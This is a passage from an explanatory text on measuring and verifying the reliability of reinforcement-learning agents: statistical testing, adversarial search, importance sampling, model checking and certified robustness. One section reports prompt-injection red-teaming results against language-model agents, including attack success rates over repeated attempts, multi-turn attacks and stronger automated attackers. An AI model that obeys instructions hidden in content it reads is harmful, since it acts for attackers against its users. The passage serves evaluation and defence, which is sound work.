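| 50 | 6% | 17 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 2% | 5 | 100,000 |

The tester can also make the opposite error. When p is 0.40 in a maze, the agent succeeds in five or more of ten episodes 37% of the time, and the tester would then clear the maze.

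### Confidence intervals and runs without a failure

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated from the results by a method that captures the true value in 95% of tests. If the agent succeeds in a share s of n episodes, a common approximation is

s ± 1.96 √(s(1 − s)/n)

For an agent that succeeds in 60% of its episodes, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 0.30 to 0.90 after 10 episodes, from 0.50 to 0.70 after 100, and from 0.57 to 0.63 after 1,000. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many episodes.

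A careful tester flags a maze only if the whole interval is below τ, clears it only if the whole interval is above τ, and otherwise leaves it undecided. The number of episodes needed depends mostly on how far p is from τ. With τ = 0.5, the interval typically excludes 0.5 after about 90 episodes if p is 0.40, 380 if p is 0.45, and 9,600 if p is 0.49.

Far fewer episodes are needed in very bad mazes. An agent with a success probability p of at least 0.5 would fail all of its first five episodes at most one time in 32, so five failures in a row are good evidence that p is below 0.5. In A's bad mazes, the agent fails all of its first five episodes 77% of the time.

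If the agent never fails, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the failure rate is known exactly. A better method is to find the largest failure probability f that would still give the agent at least a 5% chance of succeeding in all n episodes. That chance is (1 − f)ⁿ, and setting it equal to 0.05 gives f ≈ 3/n. After 300 successes and no failures, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the agent fails less than 1% of the time.

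Showing that p is above 0.9 in a maze therefore takes about 30 straight successes, and showing that it is above 0.99999 takes about 300,000. Showing that an agent falls *below* such a high threshold takes far fewer episodes. An agent whose p is exactly 0.99999 has only about a 5% chance of failing in its first 5,000 episodes, so a failure that early suggests that the agent falls below the threshold.

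### Why a search has to be followed by fresh episodes

These intervals are valid for a maze that the tester chose before seeing any results. A search keeps the mazes with the worst results, which introduces the bias that Gilewicz and colleagues avoid by measuring success on separate episodes.

If a tester runs ten episodes in each of B's 300 weaker mazes and picks the maze with the fewest successes, that count will be two or fewer with 97% probability. The tester would then estimate p at 0.2 or less, with a confidence interval that reaches no higher than 0.45, even though the true value is 0.60 in all 300 mazes. Searching more mazes makes the bias worse because there are more chances of an unlucky run.

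If the tester runs another 100 episodes in each of the roughly 50 mazes that B's first test flagged, and judges each maze on those episodes alone, about one will still have a success rate below 50%. The two stages take about 15,000 episodes, compared with 100,000 for running 100 in every maze. Retesting A's ten bad mazes would confirm all of them. But a retest can't catch a bad maze that passed the first stage by luck, so the first stage should flag mazes even on weak evidence.

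### Finding rare failures with the help of weaker agents

Random testing becomes impractical when failures are very rare. Uesato and colleagues tested agents that drive a car around simulated tracks and agents that keep a simulated humanoid standing. The driving agent fails if it hits a wall, and the humanoid agent fails if the head drops below 0.7 metres. The situation x is the shape of the track for the first task and the starting pose for the second. A typical humanoid agent trained for just under 300,000 episodes and afterwards fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the agent needed to learn the task.

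They compare this with a company that considers one crash worse than losing 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test-drive at least that far, and by the 3/n rule it would need 300 million miles without a crash to be 95% confident that its crash rate is below one per 100 million miles.

Their alternative uses a *failure-probability predictor*, a network that estimates how likely the agent is to fail from a given start. Uesato and colleagues trained it on episodes recorded while the agent was still learning and failed more often, because collecting even a few failures from the finished agent would take hundreds of thousands of episodes. They left out the beginning of training, when the agent failed constantly. The network also receives the stage of training and, where it applies, the amount of random exploration in the agent's actions, so it can distinguish failures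 caused by a dangerous start from those caused by a weak agent.

The search then works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 random tracks, or 10,000 random poses.
2. Pick the one with the highest predicted failure probability.
3. Run the agent from it once.
4. If the agent succeeds, go back to step 1.

Only step 3 needs the simulator, so the tester can reject thousands of unpromising starts with almost no computation. The table gives the average number of episodes needed to find a failure for the easiest, median and hardest of five agents.

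| Task | Method | Easiest agent | Median | Hardest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Random starts | 200 | 1,000 | 2,700 |
| Driving | Predictor | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Humanoid | Random starts | 60,000 | 110,000 | 180,000 |
| Humanoid | Starts that caused failures in training | 9,000 | 10,000 | 220,000 |
| Humanoid | Predictor | 19 | 33 | 56 |

In the median humanoid case, random testing would take 77 hours of simulation, while the predictor needs 70 minutes of training and 6 minutes of searching. Repeating the starts that had caused failures in training is simpler and usually beats random testing. But one humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those starts while still failing from others, so this method found no failures and had to fall back on random starts.

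A search of this kind finds a failed episode, but one failure doesn't show that p(x) is low. An average of 33 episodes per failure means that the humanoid fell in about 3% of episodes from the poses the predictor picked. It might always fall from 3% of those poses, or it might fall 3% of the time from each of them. With τ = 0.9, the first case includes some adversarial poses and the second includes none. To distinguish the two cases, the tester has to run the agent repeatedly from the poses where it fell.

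### Estimating the overall risk without bias

The predictor can also help to estimate how often an agent fails overall, when its starts come from their normal distribution. A tester who runs the agent mainly from dangerous starts will see too many failures, so each failure has to count for less. This correction is called *importance sampling*:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ wᵢcᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if episode i ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is the normal probability of episode i's start divided by its probability in the test.

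Uesato and colleagues prove that the most precise estimate comes from choosing each start in proportion to its normal probability times the square root of its failure probability. For example, agent A fails with probability 0.01 in 990 mazes and 0.95 in the other ten. The square roots are 0.10 and 0.97, so the tester should run about 9% of the episodes in the bad mazes instead of 1%. To correct for this, each failure in a bad maze counts as 0.11 of a failure, and each failure in an ordinary maze counts as 1.09. The estimate still averages A's true failure rate of 1.9%, but it needs about 40% fewer episodes to reach the same precision as normal sampling.

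The predictor saves far more episodes when failures are rarer. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 driving episodes with the predictor and 11,000 without it. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 with it and 510,000 without it.

An inaccurate predictor doesn't bias the estimate as long as every start that can cause a failure could be selected. But if the predictor rates a dangerous type of start as almost safe, the test will rarely include it, and most estimates will be too low. Uesato and colleagues take their results as evidence that the predictor did not miss any large group of failures. They could check this only because they had also run 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes, which a tester with a real robot can't do.

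They also used the predictor to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. With random testing, 36 versions never failed, so the tester couldn't rank them. The version chosen using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to pick. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the last version was not the most reliable.

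Even the reference measurements in this comparison were uncertain. They took 160,000 episodes per version and 231 days of processor time in total, and two versions still never failed. Uesato and colleagues assigned these two a failure rate of 1 in 160,000, which they describe as conservative, but under the 3/n bound the rate could be up to three times as high.

The method assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in ways related to the failures of the finished one. The search works as long as the starts are ranked correctly, even if the predicted probabilities are far too high, as they usually are when they come from weaker agents. The assumption fails if the agent develops a new weakness late in training, for example by learning a faster way to recover its balance that doesn't work from some poses.

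Xu and colleagues' parking agent, which failed in some situations recorded as passes, may be an example. As a precaution, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the predictor and using the random tests' result if they turn up several failures. This takes at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone.

### Attackers who can try again

A low failure rate may give little protection against somebody who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

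1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

| Success rate of one attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |

An agent that withstands a single attempt 98% of the time easily passes a threshold of τ = 0.9. If an episode includes 100 attempts and the agent has to withstand them all, p(x) is only 0.13. p(x) stays above 0.9 only if each attempt succeeds no more than about 0.1% of the time, and showing that takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

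### Figures for language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents now publish results for repeated attack attempts. These agents read text and act through software tools, for instance by editing code or sorting email. The figures below concern *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads. The attack succeeds if the agent obeys.

In June 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published results from Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI security. The results were for 1 and 100 attempts in 19 scenarios. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) covers a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios and up to 15 attempts.

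| Model | Test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 0.1% | – | – | 9.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | June | 0.1% | – | – | 6.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 0.1% | – | – | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | – |

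The three models in the June test look identical after one attempt, but after 100 attempts the attacks succeed twice as often against Opus 4.8 as against Mythos 5. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant of the other developers' models in the September test, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most had rates between 24% and 53%.

The benchmark also changes. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July results, in which Opus 5 scored 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after 15. On the September version, which had new scenarios and attacks, it scored 4.8% after 15 attempts. It is therefore safest to compare models on the same version of the test.

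Gray Swan's choice of attacks creates a selection effect similar to the one in the maze search. Gray Swan collects attacks in public competitions and keeps those that work against several models. Some are tailored to the models in the competition, so those models tend to do worse on the benchmark than other models. Anthropic now leaves the targeted models out of its results to keep the comparison fair. The remaining results probably still overstate the success rate of an average attack, because Gray Swan selected the attacks for their success.

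### When attempts are not independent

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If an attacker breaks two scenarios out of ten every time and never breaks the other eight, the average success rate is 20% after one attempt and still 20% after 100.

Anthropic's tests show a strong effect of this kind. The table compares the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded with the number the formula predicts from the average success rate. All the results come from tests without additional safeguards.

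| Model and task | Attempts per scenario | Average success rate | Predicted scenarios broken | Actual scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 200 | 7.03% | 40 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Mythos 5, coding | 200 | 0.45% | 24 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Opus 5, using a computer screen | 200 | 0.18% | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1, browsing the web | 10 | 2.64% | 26 of 110 | 10 of 110 |

The 0.18% for Opus 5 comes from five successes in 2,800 attempts, all in the same scenario. If successes were equally likely in all 14 scenarios, five successes would all occur in the same scenario about once in 38,000 tests.

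An earlier result departs even further from the formula. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 when it used a computer screen, and the breach rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the breach rate would have reached 95% after 15 attempts. Breaking 11 scenarios out of 14 would give a rate of 78.6%, so there were probably a few scenarios that the attacker couldn't break at all.

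Repeated attempts at the same scenario also make it harder to tell how much evidence a test provides. None of the 8,000 coding attempts against Mythos Preview succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the 3/n bound on the success rate would be 0.04%. But they cover only 40 scenarios, so a tester estimating the share of new scenarios an attacker could break has 40 observations, which gives a bound of 7.5%.

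Small differences in the number of broken scenarios are often due to chance. When Anthropic added safeguards to Mythos 5, the number of broken coding scenarios rose from 8 to 11, because a few scenarios went from no successful attacks in 200 attempts to one. Anthropic calculated that a difference of this size would arise by chance about 45% of the time.

An attacker who learns from a refusal may also do better on the next message, so the success rate can rise faster than the formula predicts. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests of 15 models with single messages and with conversations that averaged about five messages. Against GPT-5.4, single messages succeeded 2.7% of the time and conversations 24.7%, about twice the 12% that independent messages would give. Against Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 3.6% and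 16.2%, almost exactly what independence predicts. Against Amazon's Nova Micro, conversations succeeded less often than single messages, 30.9% of the time compared with 64.9%. Cisco used different prompts for the two tests, so the comparison is rough, but the single-message rate is a poor guide to the success rate in conversations.

More attempts reduce sampling error but don't make up for a weak attacker. In the September coding test, Gray Swan's older automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of 8,000 attempts against Opus 5, and a newer one succeeded in 90.93%.

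### Stopping a test early

Running thousands of episodes is rarely possible on a real robot. According to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), hardware takes effort to set up and calibrate, complex policies run slowly, and results usually arrive one at a time from one or a few robots. Comparing two policies is harder than testing one because chance affects both sets of results. If one policy succeeds 80% of the time and another 90%, a conventional test needs about 200 trials of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

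A conventional test also requires the tester to fix the number of trials in advance and wait for all of them. Checking after every few trials and stopping as soon as the difference looks significant produces more false positives. If two policies are equally good and the tester checks ten times at even intervals, using a test with a nominal error rate of 5%, the tester will wrongly find a difference about 19% of the time.

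*Sequential* tests account for these repeated checks. In a simple one for a maze with τ = 0.5, the tester runs episodes until the numbers of successes and failures differ by eight, then flags the maze if there are more failures or clears it if there are more successes. When p is 0.60, this rule wrongly flags the maze less than 4% of the time and takes 37 episodes on average. A fixed-length test would need about 75 episodes for the same accuracy. In B's easy mazes, where p is 0.99, the sequential test takes about eight episodes.

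Running ten episodes on each of B's 1,000 mazes would take 10,000 episodes and wrongly flag 50 mazes. The rule needs about 17,000 episodes, with the extra ones run on mazes where the verdict is in doubt, and wrongly flags 11.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* applies the same principle to comparing two robot policies on trials that end in success or failure. Its method, STEP, is designed to reach a statistically significant result in as few trials as possible, up to a maximum set in advance.

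*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to other measures, such as partial scores, and tests it on data from simulations and real robots. A partial score can distinguish two policies in fewer trials because each trial provides more information than a pass or fail. But it can also favour the wrong policy when the aim is to reach the goal. In a five-step task, a robot that always completes four steps averages 4 but never finishes. A robot that completes all five steps half the time and two steps otherwise averages 3.5 but has p(x) = 0.5.

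## Whether a failed search shows robustness or a proof is needed

An agent has an adversarial example if a search finds a bad situation and fresh episodes confirm it. When a search finds nothing, either the agent is robust or the search was too weak. For example, Wang and colleagues' first Go adversary never beat the version of KataGo that could no longer pass too early, but their second adversary did.

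Verification is an attempt to prove that the agent always meets the threshold τ. The proof can cover situations, showing that p(x) ≥ τ for every x in scope, or attacks, showing that the agent reaches its goal with probability at least τ under every attack within the budget.

### Calculating the probability exactly

*Probabilistic model checking* replaces sampled episodes with a calculation. It needs a model of the environment that lists every state and gives the probability of each next state after each action. The policy determines which action the agent takes in each state, so combining it with the model produces a *Markov chain*, a set of states with a fixed probability for each step from one to another.

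Suppose the slippery cell in the nine-cell grid becomes harder to leave. Whichever move the agent tries there, it slides into the pit with probability 0.1, stays put with probability 0.3 and moves as intended with probability 0.6. The agent still goes right, up, right and up, which gives this chain:

| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Slippery cell | 1 |
| Slippery cell | Centre | 0.6 |
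| Slippery cell | Slippery cell | 0.3 |
| Slippery cell | Pit | 0.1 |
| Centre | Cell below the goal | 1 |
| Cell below the goal | Goal | 1 |

The agent always reaches the goal from the centre. With no time limit, its probability p of reaching the goal from the slippery cell therefore satisfies

p = 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × p + 0.1 × 0

so p = 0.6/0.7, or about 0.857. With the original limit of eight steps, the agent can afford to stay put only four times, and p falls to 0.855. The model then also has to record how many steps are left, so nine cells become up to 81 states.

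The agent just passes at τ = 0.85. A tester who ran episodes instead would typically need about 19,000 of them to show this.

### Checking every attack at once

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to neural networks under attack. The tool begins at the starting state, computes the network's action, adds the states that this action can lead to, and repeats. It can then calculate the probability of complicated events, such as a taxi running out of fuel with a passenger on board.

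The *property impact* of an attack is the change it causes in such a probability. To measure it, Gross and colleagues use a gradient attack to alter one feature of the observation, such as the fuel level, in every state. They then rebuild the chain and recalculate the probability. The result is exact for that attack but doesn't cover any other.

To cover the rest, they find every action that a change of up to ε in the feature could lead the network to choose in each state. The attacker can pick any of these actions, and the model checker computes which choices raise or lower the probability most. This solves the attacker's reinforcement learning problem from the observation view exactly, rather than by trial and error. A policy is *(ε, α)-robust* if the largest possible impact is at most α.

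In the grid, an attacker who keeps repeating the earlier false report that the agent is still at the start stops it from ever reaching the goal. The largest harmful impact is therefore 0.855, so the agent is not robust at α = 0.1.

The table shows how much different attacks raised the probability of an unwanted event in four small simulated tasks. The gradient attack on all features could change each one by up to ε, while the other two columns cover changes to a single feature.

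| Task and feature | ε | Unwanted event | Gradient attack, one feature | Gradient attack, all features | Exact worst case, one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, job status | 1 | Drives forever with a passenger | 0.19 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Taxi, job status | 1 | Drives forever without a passenger | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Taxi, fuel level | 2 | Runs out of fuel with a passenger | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Avoiding obstacles, obstacle position | 1 | Collision within 100 steps | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
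| Power grid, non-renewable output | 1 | Blackout within 100 steps | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Stock trading, selling price | 1 | Bankruptcy | 0.08 | 0 | 0.81 |

The attack on all features had no effect in either of the first two rows. It failed in the first even though changing the job status alone could raise the probability by 0.44. In the second, the exact check proves that no permitted change to the job status can cause the event.

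Each exact check took 2 to 65 seconds on a laptop. But modelling all the attacker's options takes more memory than modelling a single attack, so Gross and colleagues recommend the one-feature gradient attack for larger tasks.

They also trained the taxi agent for another 5,000 episodes against the attack on its job status. That attack had no impact afterward, but the same kind of attack on any other feature now had an impact of 1. A tester who repeated only the original attack would have concluded that the agent had become robust.

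### The best possible probability and a required one

Model checking evaluates an existing policy, while planning programs have the related task of finding one. *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet, 2016) distinguishes two versions of this task. In *MaxProb*, the task is to find the policy with the highest possible chance of reaching the goal. In *AtLeastProb*, it is to find any policy whose chance is at least a required level θ, or prove that none exists.

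AtLeastProb can be easier because the planner can stop early. The planner keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best possible probability and narrows the gap as it explores. If the bounds are 0.55 and 0.80, θ = 0.5 is achievable and θ = 0.9 is not, so the planner can stop for either threshold, but it has to continue for θ = 0.7. On more than 1,000 tasks, stopping early let the planners solve about 8% more tasks at θ = 0.2 and 7% more at θ = 0.9.

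A proof that no policy can reach θ also shows that a failure is unavoidable. If the best possible chance of reaching the goal in a maze is 0.7, every agent falls below τ = 0.9 there. In the grid, an agent that goes up first always reaches the goal, so the tested agent's failure, at 0.855, was avoidable.

Sometimes the tester wants the impossibility proof. In simulated security tests, the planner plays a hacker. Steinmetz and colleagues give the example of asking whether a hacker could break into a customer data server with a probability above 0.01.

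### Guarantees from adding noise

Changing the agent can give a guarantee even without a model of the environment. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add random noise to every observation before the agent uses it. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's changes, observations look much alike with and without an attack, which limits how much the attack can change the agent's results.

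Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let B be the attacker's budget for the whole episode, measured as the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. If the noisy agent reaches its goal with probability p when nobody attacks it, then under any attack within the budget

goal-reaching probability ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The table gives the guaranteed probability for two agents.

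| B/σ | p = 0.95 without an attack | p = 0.99 without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

To guarantee τ = 0.9 against an attacker with B = σ, the agent needs a p of about 0.989 when not under attack. More noise improves the guarantee for a given p, but it also makes the task harder, which lowers p.

The guarantee covers attackers who watch the agent and save their budget for critical moments. It holds even if individual actions change, whereas earlier methods had to certify every action and could guarantee little about the total reward if they failed to certify even one. But it applies only to the noisy agent, and the bound holds with 95% confidence rather than certainty because Kumar and colleagues estimate p from 10,000 episodes.

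The bound provably can't be improved without assumptions about the task, because there is a possible task in which an attacker could push the agent's performance down to the bound. In that task, the outcome depends entirely on one number in the first observation. An attacker can do less damage in most real tasks, so the bound can be far too pessimistic for them.

The bound was useless for a full game of Pong. A small change in one round has little effect on the next, but the bound is calculated as if it could ruin the whole game. An attacker needs a total budget of 5b to use an amount b on each of 25 rounds, so the guarantee requires five times as much noise as for one round, which is more than the agent can tolerate.

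The results were better when Pong ended after one point. In this version and in the pole-balancing task Cartpole, the noisy agent's guaranteed performance was higher than the ordinary agent's measured performance under attack. When Kumar and colleagues attacked the noisy agent, it performed much better than its guarantee, but they could not tell whether this was because the guarantee was loose or the attack was weak.

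The true worst case lies between the attack's result and the proof's bound. Suppose the best known attack lowers p to 0.85, and the proof guarantees that p is at least 0.60. The agent then fails at τ = 0.9 and passes at τ = 0.5, but it is unknown whether it passes at τ = 0.7. A stronger attack or a tighter proof could settle it.

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the attacker a separate budget at every step. An attacker who uses a full budget of 0.1 at each of 100 steps makes a total change of 1 on Kumar and colleagues' measure, so the same number means very different things in the two papers.

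CROP provides two kinds of guarantee for agents that estimate a value for each action. One is a distance within which no change to the observation can alter the agent's action. If q₁ and q₂ are the average values of the best and second-best actions under noise, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, this distance is at least

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1 and action values of 0.8 and 0.6, the certified radius is about 0.03. Increasing σ directly enlarges the radius but also tends to bring the two values closer together, which shrinks it, so each task has a best noise level.

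The other guarantee is a lower bound on the total reward. Adding noise to the whole episode gives a fairly loose bound. Wu and colleagues get a tighter one by smoothing each state separately and searching for the lowest reward an attacker could cause. They applied CROP to nine training methods and found that its bounds were often close to the rewards agents earned under real attacks.

Later work has tried to improve both the bounds and the agents. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a lower bound on total reward differently, and *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains agents to have guaranteed robustness to larger attacks.

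### Certificates for random disturbances

Other proofs cover random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, rather than attackers. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) proves that an agent will reach a target without entering an unsafe region with probability at least τ, from every starting state in a chosen set and with no time limit. This guarantee is almost exactly the threshold requirement on p(x).

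They train a second network, V, which gives every state a number. V has to meet four conditions:

- It is never negative.
- It is at most 1 in every starting state.
- It is at least 1/(1 − τ) in every unsafe state.
- Until the agent reaches the target, V falls by at least some fixed amount per step on average, wherever it is no higher than 1/(1 − τ).

For τ = 0.9, V has to be at least 10 in unsafe states. V then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with at most $1, can't go into debt and loses money on average. Such a gambler has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding $10, so the agent has at most a one in ten chance of ever entering an unsafe state. Because V keeps falling on average, the agent also can't wander forever, so it reaches the target safely with probability at least 0.9.

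The proof only shows that the agent's chance of failure is at most 10%, and the true chance may be much lower. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) uses a similar certificate that limits the failure probability to γᴺ/λ. Here λ is the level V must reach in unsafe states, γ is a rate of decrease below 1, and N is a number of steps. If γᴺ were 0.5, λ = 10 would guarantee a success probability of at least 0.95 instead of 0.9.

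Žikelić and colleagues tested their method on three simulated control tasks. The method requires a formula for how the system moves, a limit on how sharply its behaviour can change between nearby states, and the probabilities of the disturbances. A failed proof is as inconclusive as a failed search, because the agent may still meet the threshold even if training doesn't produce a valid V.

### Counting unsafe inputs in thousands of agents

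Some methods check only the network's individual decisions, so they do not need a full model of the environment. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of agents and measured how often each would break simple rules, such as never moving towards an obstacle that its sensors detect.

Their tool, ProVe, calculates with ranges of inputs instead of single inputs. In one example, both inputs to a small network lie between 0 and 1, and the calculation shows that the output lies between −5 and 9. This proves that the output never exceeds 10 but leaves open whether it can exceed 5. So ProVe splits the input ranges and repeats the calculation on each part, until almost every part is clearly safe or unsafe. The unsafe share of the input space is the agent's *adversarial rate*.

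In one experiment, 25 agents had to cross a grid with obstacles. None hit an obstacle in its 500 test episodes (about 120,000 moves in total), but ProVe found unsafe inputs for all of them. The adversarial rates averaged between 0.05 and 0.09 (presumably percentages), and the agents collided in 1.1% to 2.1% of episodes when Corsi and colleagues started them near the unsafe inputs.

An adversarial rate measures how much of the input space is unsafe, not how likely the agent is to fail. If the agents' test inputs had been spread evenly across that space, a rate of 0.05% would have meant about 60 collisions in 120,000 moves. The unsafe inputs were therefore probably in places that the agents rarely visit.

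The rules also do not cover whether the agent reaches its goal. These agents missed it in 5% to 9% of episodes because they looped endlessly, which Corsi and colleagues do not count as a safety violation. An agent that always looped would have a perfect adversarial rate and p(x) = 0.

The pattern was clearer for a simulated wheeled robot. Each of five agents collided in 1% or 2% of ordinary episodes and in 17% to 23% of episodes that started near its own unsafe inputs. When four of them started near the fifth agent's unsafe inputs, they collided only 1% to 3% of the time. These weaknesses didn't transfer between agents, unlike the maze failures that Ruderman and colleagues found. The unsafe inputs also shifted as an agent trained, which makes the weaknesses hard to remove one at a time.

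Larger networks tended to have more unsafe inputs. The average adversarial rate was higher with six layers of 256 units than with two layers of 32, at 0.20 compared with 0.09 on the grid and 4.59 compared with 1.69 for the robot. These averages cover only the four best agents of each size.

### Larger networks and agents with memory

Exact counts soon become impractical as networks grow. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares methods for mapping a network's unsafe inputs. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method called RF-ProVe found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. On a harder task, RF-ProVe found 90% in 66 seconds, while an older approximate method took 656 seconds to find 79%.

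The faster method is useful for finding where an agent needs more training. But it can't certify that the agent is safe, because an input outside the mapped region may still be unsafe.

Most of this progress concerns single decisions. Marzari and colleagues report that no standard benchmarks exist for verifying whole episodes, where small errors can build up. They also list transformers and teams of agents among the unsolved cases.

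Agents with memory are hard to verify because the same observation can lead to different actions, depending on what came before. A proof has to cover every memory the agent could really have, but if it also covers impossible ones, it may report failures that could never happen. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns which memories are realistic and then estimates how often they lead to a violation. The method can handle these agents only by estimating from random samples, so its results are not certain.

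### When a proof is worth the effort

As Mazouni and colleagues point out, ProVe needs access to the network's weights but not to the rules of the environment. *Deep statistical model checking* runs sampled episodes in a formal model of the task, so it can test a network without access to its weights, but it provides statistical evidence rather than a proof.

An exact calculation for whole episodes requires the policy's choices and a model of the environment with few enough states to list. Adding ten doors that can each be open or closed multiplies the number of states by 1,024. No one could list every state of a Go game or every picture a car's camera might take, but a search only requires running the agent. For such tasks, a search may be the only practical test, even though it leaves the worst case unknown.

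When a model is available, searching first makes sense because one confirmed failure makes a proof unnecessary. If the search finds nothing and a failure would be serious, an exact check is much more useful than a longer run of the same search. For example, in the taxi results, the gradient attack on all features found nothing, even though changing the fuel level alone could make the failure certain.

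A correct proof may not hold for the real system if its model is inaccurate. Suppose the real floor sends the agent from the slippery cell into the pit 20% of the time instead of the 10% assumed in the model, and the agent moves as intended only 50% of the time. Its chance of reaching the goal within eight steps is then 0.71, below the 0.855 that the model checker calculated. Running the agent on the real floor could reveal the error, but rechecking the same model could not.
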